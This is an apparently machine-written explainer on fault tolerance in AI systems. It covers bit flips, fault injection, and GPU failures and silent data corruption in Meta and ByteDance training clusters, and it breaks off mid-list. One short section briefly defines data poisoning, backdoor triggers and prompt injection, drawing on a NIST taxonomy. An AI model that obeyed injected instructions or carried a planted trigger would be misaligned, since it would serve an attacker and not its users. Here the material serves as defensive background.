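# Vulnerabilities and Fault Tolerance of AI Systems, and How They Are Studied

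## Faults, attacks and the parts of an AI system they reach

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving acceptable service while part of it is faulty. Computer engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same problem because they run on the same chips and memory as other programs. They also have weaknesses of their own. Training data shapes their behaviour, and it can contain mistakes or material that somebody planted. Many AI systems now also act on text that strangers wrote.

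A cosmic particle can corrupt a memory cell, and a web page can hide a hostile instruction. For a long time, different professions dealt with these problems, but both raise the question of whether a problem in one part of a system will make its output wrong. The answer may depend on the system's architecture, the way its designers arranged its parts. Researchers try to find out by deliberately causing the damage and measuring its effects.

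### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that apply to both accidents and attacks. A fault is a defect or disturbance in part of the system. An error is the wrong internal value or state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong behaviour at the system's output, and many errors never cause one.

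Suppose a car has a camera and a program that names the road signs in each picture. A particle strikes the memory chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1 in one of the millions of numbers that the program computes with. This bit flip is a fault, and it is dormant until the program uses the number. When the program multiplies by the number, it gets a wrong product, which is an error, and the error spreads as later steps use the product. The error may still die out, for example if "stop sign" was so far ahead of the other answers that the disturbance only narrows its lead. If the lead disappears and the program reports a speed limit, the program has failed. The wrong label is then an external fault for the controller that works the brakes.

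A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a fault or an attack cause a failure. In the car, it might be memory without an error-correcting code (ECC), a set of extra stored bits used to detect and repair some bit flips. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair any single flip in the group and detect, but not repair, any two. Small devices often omit ECC to save power and space.

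Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to radiation that enters a system because it lacks shielding. In their terms, an attack is a malicious fault from outside the system. It differs from radiation in that a person chooses the fault and will choose a harmful one.

### Inside a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network converts its input, such as a picture or text, into numbers and passes them through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and shifting each weight a little in the direction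 that reduces the difference. Inference is the use of the trained network, normally with the weights fixed.

How long a fault's effects last depends partly on where it occurs. A model uses the same weights for every input, so a flipped bit in a weight can cause errors repeatedly until someone reloads the model. An activation is used for one input and then discarded, but during training an error in an activation can persist because the next update may carry it into the weights.

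Four architectures matter most for comparisons. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes how closely each patch matches each filter. The network uses the same weights at every position, so one wrong weight can affect the results across the whole image.

The transformer dates from 2017, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes its spread from language to vision, code and science. It splits its input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image) and computes in each layer how much every token should draw on the others, an operation called self-attention. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026), a study of image-classifying transformers, points out that faults near the places where layers write to this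 stream enter the main pathway with nothing to dampen them.

A mixture of experts is usually a transformer in which many separate blocks of weights, called experts, replace some of the large blocks. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Most of the weights are therefore idle at any moment, so a fault in them can stay dormant. A fault in the router can send tokens to the wrong experts.

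A state-space model processes a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, which it updates at every step. Depending on the update, an error in the state can fade after a few steps or persist through the rest of the sequence.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

Networks mostly compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. A group of exponent bits fixes the order of magnitude, and the fraction bits fill in the digits. The 16-bit format float16 has 1 sign bit $s$, 5 exponent bits that form a whole number $E$, and 10 fraction bits that form a whole number $F$. For ordinary values of $E$, from 1 to 30, the number is

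$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{1024}\right).$$

The number 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so $E$ is 14, or 01110 in binary, and $F$ is 0. If the top exponent bit flips, $E$ becomes 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, $F$ becomes 1 and the number barely changes.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 (float16) | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
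| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. If the top exponent bit flips in 1.0, $E$ becomes 31, which float16 reserves for infinity and undefined results ("not a number", or NaN), and the result here is infinity. The same flip turns 2.0 into 0. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) show this dependence in *TreeFI*, using ResNet8, a small convolutional network with 32-bit numbers. They made 65,536 single flips at each of two bit positions in the activations of one layer. For the same bit position, accuracy fell sharply when the original value was in some ranges and barely changed when it was in others.

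The effect of a bit flip depends on the number format. The 32-bit format float32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and bfloat16, a common format for training large models, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. In both, the flip that turned 0.5 into 32,768 gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Developers also compress weights into 8-bit integers with a shared scale factor, where a single flip moves a weight by at most 128 of the 256 available steps. An experiment that compares one architecture in bfloat16 with another in 8-bit integers therefore changes both the architecture and the format, and the format could easily explain any difference in the results.

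### What can go wrong, and who chooses it

Vulnerabilities differ in which part of the system a fault disturbs, and both accidents and attacks can affect each part.

| What the fault disturbs | Chance chooses the fault | An attacker chooses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A worn circuit miscalculates, or radiation upsets it | Somebody disturbs the power supply or heats the memory |
| Stored weights | A random bit flips | Somebody flips selected bits, or offers a doctored model for download |
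| Inputs | Blur, noise, bad light | Small alterations that change the answer |
| Training data | Wrong labels, damaged records | Planted documents or pictures |
| Instructions | An unclear or mistaken request | Hostile instructions, typed in or hidden in a web page |
| Other agents | A partner system makes an honest mistake | A compromised partner sends false messages |

An agent, in the last row, is a system that lets an AI model take actions, such as browsing or running programs, and feeds the results back to the model. For the entry on heating memory, Avižienis and colleagues give the example of somebody who warms a memory chip with a hairdryer until the resulting errors let them get around the software's security.

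The usual reference for the right-hand column is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

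Attacks on the training stage are called poisoning. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself. In backdoor poisoning, the planted material teaches the model to react to a trigger, a pattern or phrase that the attacker can use later. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker alters an input to change the model's answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Generative models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In the direct form, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker places instructions in a document or web page that the system will fetch while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

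An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results, extract private information or, with generative models, get around the developer's limits on use. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send queries and read the answers. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed opponent in order to learn the worst case. They include adaptive attacks, whose designers know the system's defence. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The equivalent for accidents is a fault model, a statement of which faults occur, where, when and how often.

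The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes accidents, meaning failures that occur without an adversary. It also leaves attacks on the underlying computing platform, including most attacks through hardware, to ordinary cybersecurity. The older dependability literature covers accidents and these hardware attacks.

### What engineers aim for

Nearly every remedy uses redundancy, which is more of something than the task needs, such as the extra bits in ECC, spare machines, or a second run of the same calculation. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the redundancy that designers add for protection from unintentional redundancy, which almost every system contains and which sometimes stops an error by luck.

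The survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect errors in matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a network's computing time. Before multiplying two tables of numbers, the program adds a row to the first table that holds the sum of each column. After the multiplication, the last row of the product should equal the column sums of the rows above it, and a mismatch means an error occurred. If the program also adds a column of row sums to the second table, it can locate and repair a single wrong entry. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so a practical check has to allow a small discrepancy, and it misses errors below that size. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware gives a wrong result and no alarm goes off.

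Containment keeps a detected or suspected error inside one part of the system. Recovery returns the system to a correct state, often an earlier one. A training run, for example, can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights and settings. Masking stops an error inside the system from reaching the output, as when three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking also hides the loss of spare parts, so a system can run without visible trouble until the last one fails. Practical designs therefore combine masking with detection.

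When some loss of quality is unavoidable, engineers hope for graceful degradation, in which quality falls gradually as damage increases. For example, a classifier degrades gracefully if its accuracy drops from 95% to 94% after one bit flip and to 90% after ten, but not if it gives random answers after the first flip.

The effectiveness of each of these techniques is called its coverage, roughly the probability that it works once a fault has occurred. Coverage is lower when the protective mechanism has defects of its own or when real faults differ from those its designers assumed. Redundant copies help only to the extent that they fail independently. If a bit flip makes one of three identical neural networks give a wrong output, the other two can outvote it, but if one misclassifies an altered image, all three will. Avižienis and colleagues call such failures common-mode failures.

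### The basic experiment

Natural faults are too rare and too hard to observe for most purposes, so researchers inject faults deliberately. Fault injection methods range from aiming a particle beam at a chip to using software to change a number in memory. The experimenter first runs the system without a fault and keeps the result as a reference, called the golden run. They then repeat the run on the same inputs with one fault added, compare the two results, and undo the fault before injecting another.

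Bhaduri and colleagues followed this procedure with two vision transformers. The smaller, ViT-Tiny, sorts satellite pictures into ten classes and has about 5.5 million float32 weights, or 177 million bits. Without faults, it classified 97.9% of its test pictures correctly. In each trial, the program flipped one of the 32 bits in a randomly chosen weight, measured accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures, and restored the original weight. A trial counted as a failure if accuracy dropped by more than a set tolerance or if the calculation produced infinities or NaNs.

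About 3% of the flips caused a failure. Most of those failures were collapses rather than modest losses, so a single flip usually did either almost no harm or severe harm. The damage was concentrated in the exponent bits and in the normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. If flipping the top exponent bit nearly always caused a failure and other flips were nearly always harmless, the expected failure rate would be about 3.1%, because the top exponent bit is one of 32 bits.

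The share of harmful flips in the field could well be lower than 3%. In the fault model Bhaduri and colleagues describe, the program first picks one of the network's arrays of weights, with equal chances for each, and then a weight inside it. Small arrays, such as those of the normalization layers, thus receive far more flips than their share of the memory, and they seem to be the sensitive ones. In the field, particles hit large arrays more often than small ones. The model also allows only one flip at a time. Bires and colleagues, who make the same assumption, note that real hardware faults can change several bits at once or come in related groups.

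Nobody can try every bit. At ten seconds a trial, ViT-Tiny alone would take more than 56 years. Experimenters therefore draw a random sample, and *Statistical Fault Injection*, a paper on integrated circuits, brought in the practice of stating how far such a sample can be trusted, which earlier articles had left out. The number of trials needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected failure rate, $e$ the margin of error and $z$ a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). With no idea of $p$, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest $n$. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes 9,604 trials, or about 9,600. The size of the network hardly enters into it, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than one of a small country.

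An experimenter who already expects a rate near 3% needs only about 1,100 trials for the same margin of one percentage point. But that margin is large relative to a 3% rate, and comparing architectures takes more trials. If one network fails after 3% of flips and another after 2.5%, each needs some 8,200 trials before the margin of error on the difference shrinks to half a percentage point, the size of the difference itself. Even then, the experiment would miss the difference about half the time. Better sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Bires and colleagues group the stored values into ranges in which a flip has similar effects, and run most of their trials on ranges that are common and hard to predict. Their method needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an established alternative.

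The failure rate can be above zero even when no trial fails. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So at 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 1% after 300 trials without a failure.

This arithmetic holds for random faults. Ten thousand random flips without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but a network with 177 million bits, like ViT-Tiny, could still have up to about 53,000 harmful bits, and an attacker may need only one. Tests of attacks therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, which depends on how capable and persistent the attacker was. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has. Developers adopt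 most defences because they appear to work, and a better attack can show that they don't.

### The belief that neural networks tolerate faults by nature

Long before bit-flip experiments on transformers, many researchers expected neural networks to withstand damage well, because the brain loses cells without losing its abilities. *Operational Decision Support in the Presence of Uncertainties* (2017) presents fault tolerance as a trait common to biological and artificial networks and credits the observation to the physicist John Hopfield. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that recovers a whole memory from part of it and whose behaviour changes little when single units fail. According to *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019), fault tolerance was still a major reason for studying neural networks in the 2000s.

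The belief that neural networks tolerate faults can be tested as two claims. The first is that a network's knowledge is spread across so many weights that no single one matters much, and the second is that quality declines gradually as random damage accumulates. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) reports a stronger version from earlier work, in which a network automatically becomes more tolerant as it gains units.

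The early evidence was mixed. The 2015 paper cites a finding that pruning, the removal of units that contribute little, did not significantly reduce fault tolerance, which is surprising if the tolerance came from spare units. Other work it reviews found that networks do not always keep working after losing units, and that tolerance has to come from a suitable training method. A more basic objection was that a trained network uses all its resources, leaving none in reserve.

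Liu and colleagues give more specific reasons for expecting tolerance. Many activation functions flatten small disturbances. Pooling layers, common in convolutional networks, merge neighbouring values into one. A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can shift a good deal before the answer changes. These reasons are sound when errors are small, but weaker when a value jumps from 0.5 to 32,768. An activation function that only replaces negative numbers with zero lets that value through, and a pooling step that keeps the largest of several values will select it. Liu and colleagues say that natural tolerance does not guarantee protection against hardware faults, and report that accuracy varies widely depending on where the faults occur.

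## Training runs that keep going when chips fail: Meta's clusters

Any natural tolerance a neural network has to faults doesn't help when a chip stops working in the middle of training. The calculation halts, and the harm depends on how much work the run loses and how soon it can resume. Such faults are at least easy to notice, but they are very frequent in a large cluster. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

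Faulty GPUs, including the connections between them, caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, and the GPUs' high-speed memory caused another 72. Together these account for slightly more than half. Only two CPUs failed in the whole period. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software handled the other stops. TweakTown reports that the job spent over 90% of its time making progress, even with an interruption every three hours.

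### Why one GPU can stop 16,384

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, far too many for one GPU to hold, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a study of how such jobs perform, gives the layout for the last stage of training:

| Type of parallelism | What engineers divide | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | The large multiplications inside each layer | 8 |
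| Pipeline | The stack of layers, in consecutive groups | 16 |
| Context | Long training texts, in stretches | 16 |
| Data | The training examples, among complete copies of the model | 8 |

The first three splits spread each of the model's eight copies, called replicas, over 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 GPUs. If one GPU fails, its share of every multiplication is missing, so the layer cannot finish and later layers get no input. The other seven replicas can complete the step they are on but cannot go on to the next, because each step ends with a sum that needs a contribution from every replica. This sum combines their gradients, the numbers that indicate how each weight should change, so that every copy makes the same update.

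Engineers call this synchronous training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle at Meta and elsewhere. The communication software usually fixes its list of members at the start and cannot drop one later, so when one fails, even the working GPUs have to reconnect and go back to the last checkpoint.

The network's architecture makes little difference here. A convolutional network or a state-space model divided in the same way would stop just as a transformer does. Tolerance of this fault depends on how the machines are arranged and on the software that runs them.

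### How failures multiply with the number of GPUs

Suppose that GPUs fail independently and that each has the same mean time to failure $m$, whatever its age. The chance that one GPU is still working after time $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$. A synchronous job needs all $N$ of them, and the chance that all are still working is

$$\left(e^{-t/m}\right)^N = e^{-t/(m/N)}.$$

This is the formula for a single device whose mean time to failure is $m/N$, so doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between failures.

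Llama 3 used about 21.2 million GPU-hours in the 54 days, or roughly 50,700 for each unexpected interruption. At that rate:

| GPUs in the job | Mean time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years |
| 8 (one server) | 9 months |
| 1,024 | 2 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes |

Meta's later figures show that the assumption of a constant failure rate per GPU is weak. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a much lower rate than Llama 3's. Engineers had addressed particular failure modes and were removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, fell to 7.4% of interruptions, and memory became the leading cause at 22.9%.

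At the 32,000-GPU job's rate of interruptions per GPU, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, so the rate per GPU was almost three times as high in the larger cluster. That cluster spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may be part of the reason.

### Prometheus

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, with about a million planned. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of the cluster. During training of the Muse Wonder models, Meta counted about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the average interval between interruptions to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. That is close to the Llama 3 rate, on newer hardware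 that links 72 GPUs into one unit instead of eight.

Lee and colleagues also report goodput, the share of a job's potential output that is useful work. Goodput was over 85% in pre-training, the long first stage on large amounts of data, and over 90% in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts.

ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, a Russian account that draws on The Register and Meta's figures, reports that the cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. A year later, the rate was about 11 a day. At the initial rate, a job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped about every 86 seconds.

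The figure of 11 interruptions a day works out to one per 17,500 GPU-hours, which doesn't match the figure of one per 47,000 GPU-hours, or about four a day. The two figures may count different events or cover different months. The improvement is around 99% with either figure.

Many of the early problems came from the links between GPUs. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports 5,184 signal connections in each group of 72 GPUs, and according to ServerNews, even a slight loss of signal quality caused repeated reconnections. Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests them before a rack goes into service. Its target is two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, or about 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a single job on a million GPUs would still be interrupted about every six minutes.

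### Finding the failed machine

Recovery starts with finding out what broke. Meta (2025) describes the simplest case as a device that does not power on or does not appear in the system, which a routine health check will catch. Transient faults are harder, because a device may fail only when it is hot or under a certain load. Engineers look for patterns across many machines, set traps for the conditions, and sometimes run artificial workloads to provoke the fault. (Silent data corruption escapes this kind of check.)

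In a synchronous job, one stuck GPU makes thousands of others look stuck. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool traces which group operations are waiting for others until it reaches the one blocking the job. It then does the same for the GPUs within that operation, to find one that never joined or that joined but made no progress.

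They tested the tool by fault injection, causing about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs over several days. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases, and in the rest it gave a short list of candidates that included the faulty server. However, each job used only hundreds of GPUs and every injected failure made its job hang, so the result may not hold for much larger jobs or other kinds of failure.

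### How often to save

Once engineers have replaced the machine, the run resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. In 1974 J. W. Young published an approximation for the checkpoint interval that minimizes the total time lost.

Let $S$ be the time that one save takes, $T$ the interval between saves, and $M$ the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share $S/T$ of the run. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys $T/2$ of work, and it does so once in every $M$. The total share lost is about

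$$\frac{S}{T} + \frac{T}{2M},$$

which is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{2SM}.$$

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, $M$, was about 186 minutes. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 186}$, or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would each take 5.2% of the time, or 10.4% together. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since doubling it would raise the total loss only to 13%.

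Detecting a failure and restarting the job take time too. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives parameters for a Meta cluster. Detection takes 60 seconds and a restart takes six minutes. The job saves its progress every 250 seconds, and each save takes 50 milliseconds. The cluster has 1,024 racks of 72 GPUs, or 73,728 GPUs in all. On average, each tray of two GPUs fails once in 20,000 hours, and each rack has a fault of its own once in 10,000 hours. At these combined rates, a failure occurs somewhere in the cluster about every 31 minutes.

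The table uses the same detection and restart times for both clusters. Each save takes one minute, and the time between saves is Young's interval, which is 19 minutes for Llama 3 and 8 minutes for the larger cluster.

| Share of time lost to | Llama 3, 1-minute saves | Llama 3, 50 ms saves | 73,728 GPUs, 1-minute saves | 73,728 GPUs, 50 ms saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 5.2% | 0.02% | 12.7% | 0.02% |
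| Repeating work | 5.2% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Detection and restart | 3.8% | 3.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Total | 14.2% | 4.9% | 48% | 29.5% |

The totals for the larger cluster are rough, because the approximation assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time needed to save or restart. Even so, fast saves remove most of the lost time at the scale of Llama 3, but on 73,728 GPUs the main loss is the seven minutes needed to detect each failure and restart, which changing the checkpoint interval cannot reduce.

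Training systems can save checkpoints faster by avoiding distant storage. *Gemini*, an earlier system unrelated to Google's models of the same name, copies checkpoints into the ordinary memory of the machines doing the training. A copy can be lost when the machine holding it fails, so the designers worked out where to place copies to maximize the chance that one survives. They also had to schedule the copying because it competes with training for the same network.

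### What idle spares are worth

In the simplest restart procedure that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the system returns all of its GPUs to a common pool and requests a new set, which can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby avoids most of that wait. On Prometheus, 64 of every 72 linked GPUs run the job and eight are hot spares, which stay powered on. ServerNews notes that a failure still interrupts the job, but recovery is much shorter. This arrangement leaves more than 11% of the GPUs idle or broken at any time.

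A job of this size needs spares because its racks would almost never all be working at once. In the cluster that Quirk and colleagues describe, about 1.8 trays fail every hour and repairs take 24 hours, so about 44 trays are out of order at any moment. Spares can be kept inside each rack or as whole racks. If a rack has no spares of its own, one broken tray makes all 72 GPUs unusable and a spare rack has to take over. With eight spare GPUs inside, the rack can lose four trays before a spare rack is needed.

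Quirk and colleagues calculated the goodput of several layouts, expressed as an equivalent number of GPUs. They started with effective training time, which they define as the share of all GPU time (including that of spares) spent on productive work. They then multiplied this share by the size of the cluster and the relative speed of each layout.

| Linked GPUs in a block | Spares inside blocks | Spare blocks | Effective training time | Goodput |
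|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72, no spares inside | 0% | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 72, eight spares inside | 11.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 36, no spares inside | 0% | 4.7% | 68.0% | 56,110 |
| 18, no spares inside | 0% | 2.6% | 66.4% | 49,912 |

The layout with eight spares in each rack, which Prometheus also uses, has about 2% higher goodput than the runner-up. This is because its idle GPUs leave electrical power for the others, which then run 3.4% faster. Its effective training time is slightly lower than that of the layout with spare racks only. Without the gain in speed, its goodput would be about 59,100, and the spare racks would be the better choice. Frequent tray failures or slow repairs also favour spares inside the rack.

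Smaller blocks reduce the number of spare blocks needed, since a broken tray takes fewer neighbours out of service. However, rules about which GPUs may work together then leave other blocks unused, and the model runs more slowly when fewer GPUs have fast links to each other.

Quirk and colleagues checked their formulas against a simulation, and the two differed by less than 1% in effective training time. Both rest on the same assumptions, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether real trays fail at the assumed rates. Prometheus's goodput of 85% may cover only the working GPUs. If so, the useful share of the whole installation is nearer 76%, because eight in every 72 GPUs are held back as idle spares.

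### Letting the other replicas continue

Even with standbys, restarting a whole job takes longer as the job grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that it took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

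Their remedy is to restart only the replica that contains the failed GPU. The steps are as follows:

1. The other replicas drop the broken one from the sum of gradients and go on training with fewer examples per step.
2. The broken replica replaces the faulty machine and reconnects its own GPUs.
3. It fetches the current weights directly from GPUs in healthy replicas while those are computing the next step.
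4. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the sum of the others' gradients, makes the same update as they do, and is level with them again.

The zero lets the replica rejoin without making the others wait. It adds nothing to the sum, yet the returning replica ends the step with the same weights as the others. This is a form of graceful degradation, in which a failure reduces the job's speed by one replica's share for a few minutes. In the Llama 3 layout, that share would be one eighth.

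On 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. ServerNews describes the same principle on Prometheus, where the remaining copies repeat the interrupted step and then continue.

Model quality may suffer because the amount of data in each step now varies with the failures. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated from the results. Training became somewhat less steady, but adjusting the size of the updates corrected this, and the final model was not significantly worse. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed, because only speed was measured at the real scale.

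### ByteDance's ByteRobust

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a system called ByteRobust to manage its training clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. ByteRobust also keeps tested machines on standby. Unlike Meta's approach, when the faulty machine is hard to identify, ByteRobust can remove a whole group of suspect machines, restart without them, and leave the exact diagnosis for later. This leaves some healthy machines idle, but thousands of others don't have to wait for the diagnosis.

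Most of the gap between ByteRobust's 97% effective training time and the 44% that Meta calculated for ordinary recovery could come from the size of the jobs. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job on 9,600 GPUs, the size of ByteRobust's, would be interrupted every 5.3 hours, and a 3% loss would be about nine and a half minutes per interruption. Meta's ordinary recovery at 100,000 GPUs took about ten minutes. Meta's 32,000-GPU job, with 95% to 97% effective training time, lost between five and eight minutes per interruption.

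## Chips that miscalculate without warning: ByteDance's training clusters

A GPU that occasionally miscalculates but keeps running is harder to deal with than one that stops, because training continues with the wrong numbers. This silent data corruption (SDC) is rare on any one chip. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed SDC for six of the 419 unexpected interruptions of its Llama 3 run, and that Google estimated one SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

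The most detailed field evidence comes from ByteDance. Two teams from the company and Chinese universities presented studies at OSDI, an operating systems conference, in July 2026. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training. Some GPUs may appear in both studies, so their counts can't be added together.

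### Failures that look like software bugs

ByteDance found 13 of the 23 GPUs because a training job went wrong. The other 10 gave wrong answers in offline tests that it had built from real training work.

Some of the failures were crashes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the program counts how many tokens the router has sent to each expert, sets aside memory to match, and sorts the tokens into it. In one incident, a defective GPU made an error in this bookkeeping, so the sizes no longer matched and the program crashed a few lines later, at a correct instruction. In another, the GPU miscalculated the remainder of a division that should have kept a token's number within the model's vocabulary, so the program tried to look up an entry that didn't exist.

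In other incidents, the job kept running but the loss jumped. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training tries to reduce it. In one case, engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, not always at the same step. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, took the machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

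Engineers usually suspect hardware last. Zheng and colleagues report that people often spent days or weeks looking for a bug in correct code.

### When defects appear and how rarely they recur

Many of the defects came to light long after the GPUs had gone into service:

| When ByteDance detected the defect | Share of defective GPUs |
|---|---|
| In tests before deployment | 25% |
| In the first two months | 25% |
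| Later in the first six months | 10% |
| Around one year after deployment | 40% |

With only 23 GPUs, 40% is about nine. A defect found late may also not be new, since earlier tests could have missed it. But there are other signs of ageing. Once a GPU had started to make errors, it usually made more over time, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that long periods of heavy calculation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of its circuits. Ma and colleagues, who worked with defective servers at Amazon, also confirm that some had passed their first tests and began to fail only after use in training.

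Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defect recurred by repeating the work that had triggered the alarm. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the lowest rate was 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. An engineer would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing a defect that rare.

The errors also depended on the number format and the input values. The researchers tested several formats on four GPUs that had first failed in matrix multiplication. All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16 and float16, the formats used for most training calculations, so a test that used only bfloat16 would have passed them. But each failed in at least one format with more digits. One GPU made errors in float32 only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its results were off by less than 0.001.

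Temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error logs, the usual warning signs, looked the same on the defective GPUs as on healthy ones. The number of memory errors that ECC recorded was also unrelated to the corruption, because ECC protects stored data and most of these defects were in the circuits that calculate.

### Replaying the original work: SDCHunter

The obvious way to find a defect that depends on the exact calculation is to repeat that calculation. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which reloads a recent checkpoint, runs the same model and data on different GPUs, and compares the results. Results from healthy GPUs should match bit for bit.

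Repeating a calculation in ordinary training can give a different result, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order. Between 2,048 and 4,096, for example, float16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again after rounding, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 2,050. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, and communication software changes the order when a network link fails.

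ByteDance therefore fixes the order of additions and messages, along with the random choices in training. Engineers call this deterministic training. It changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. ByteDance applies the same rules in normal training, so that a replay repeats exactly what happened.

The search then has four steps:

1. SDCHunter divides the replicas of the model into two halves and gives both the same data.
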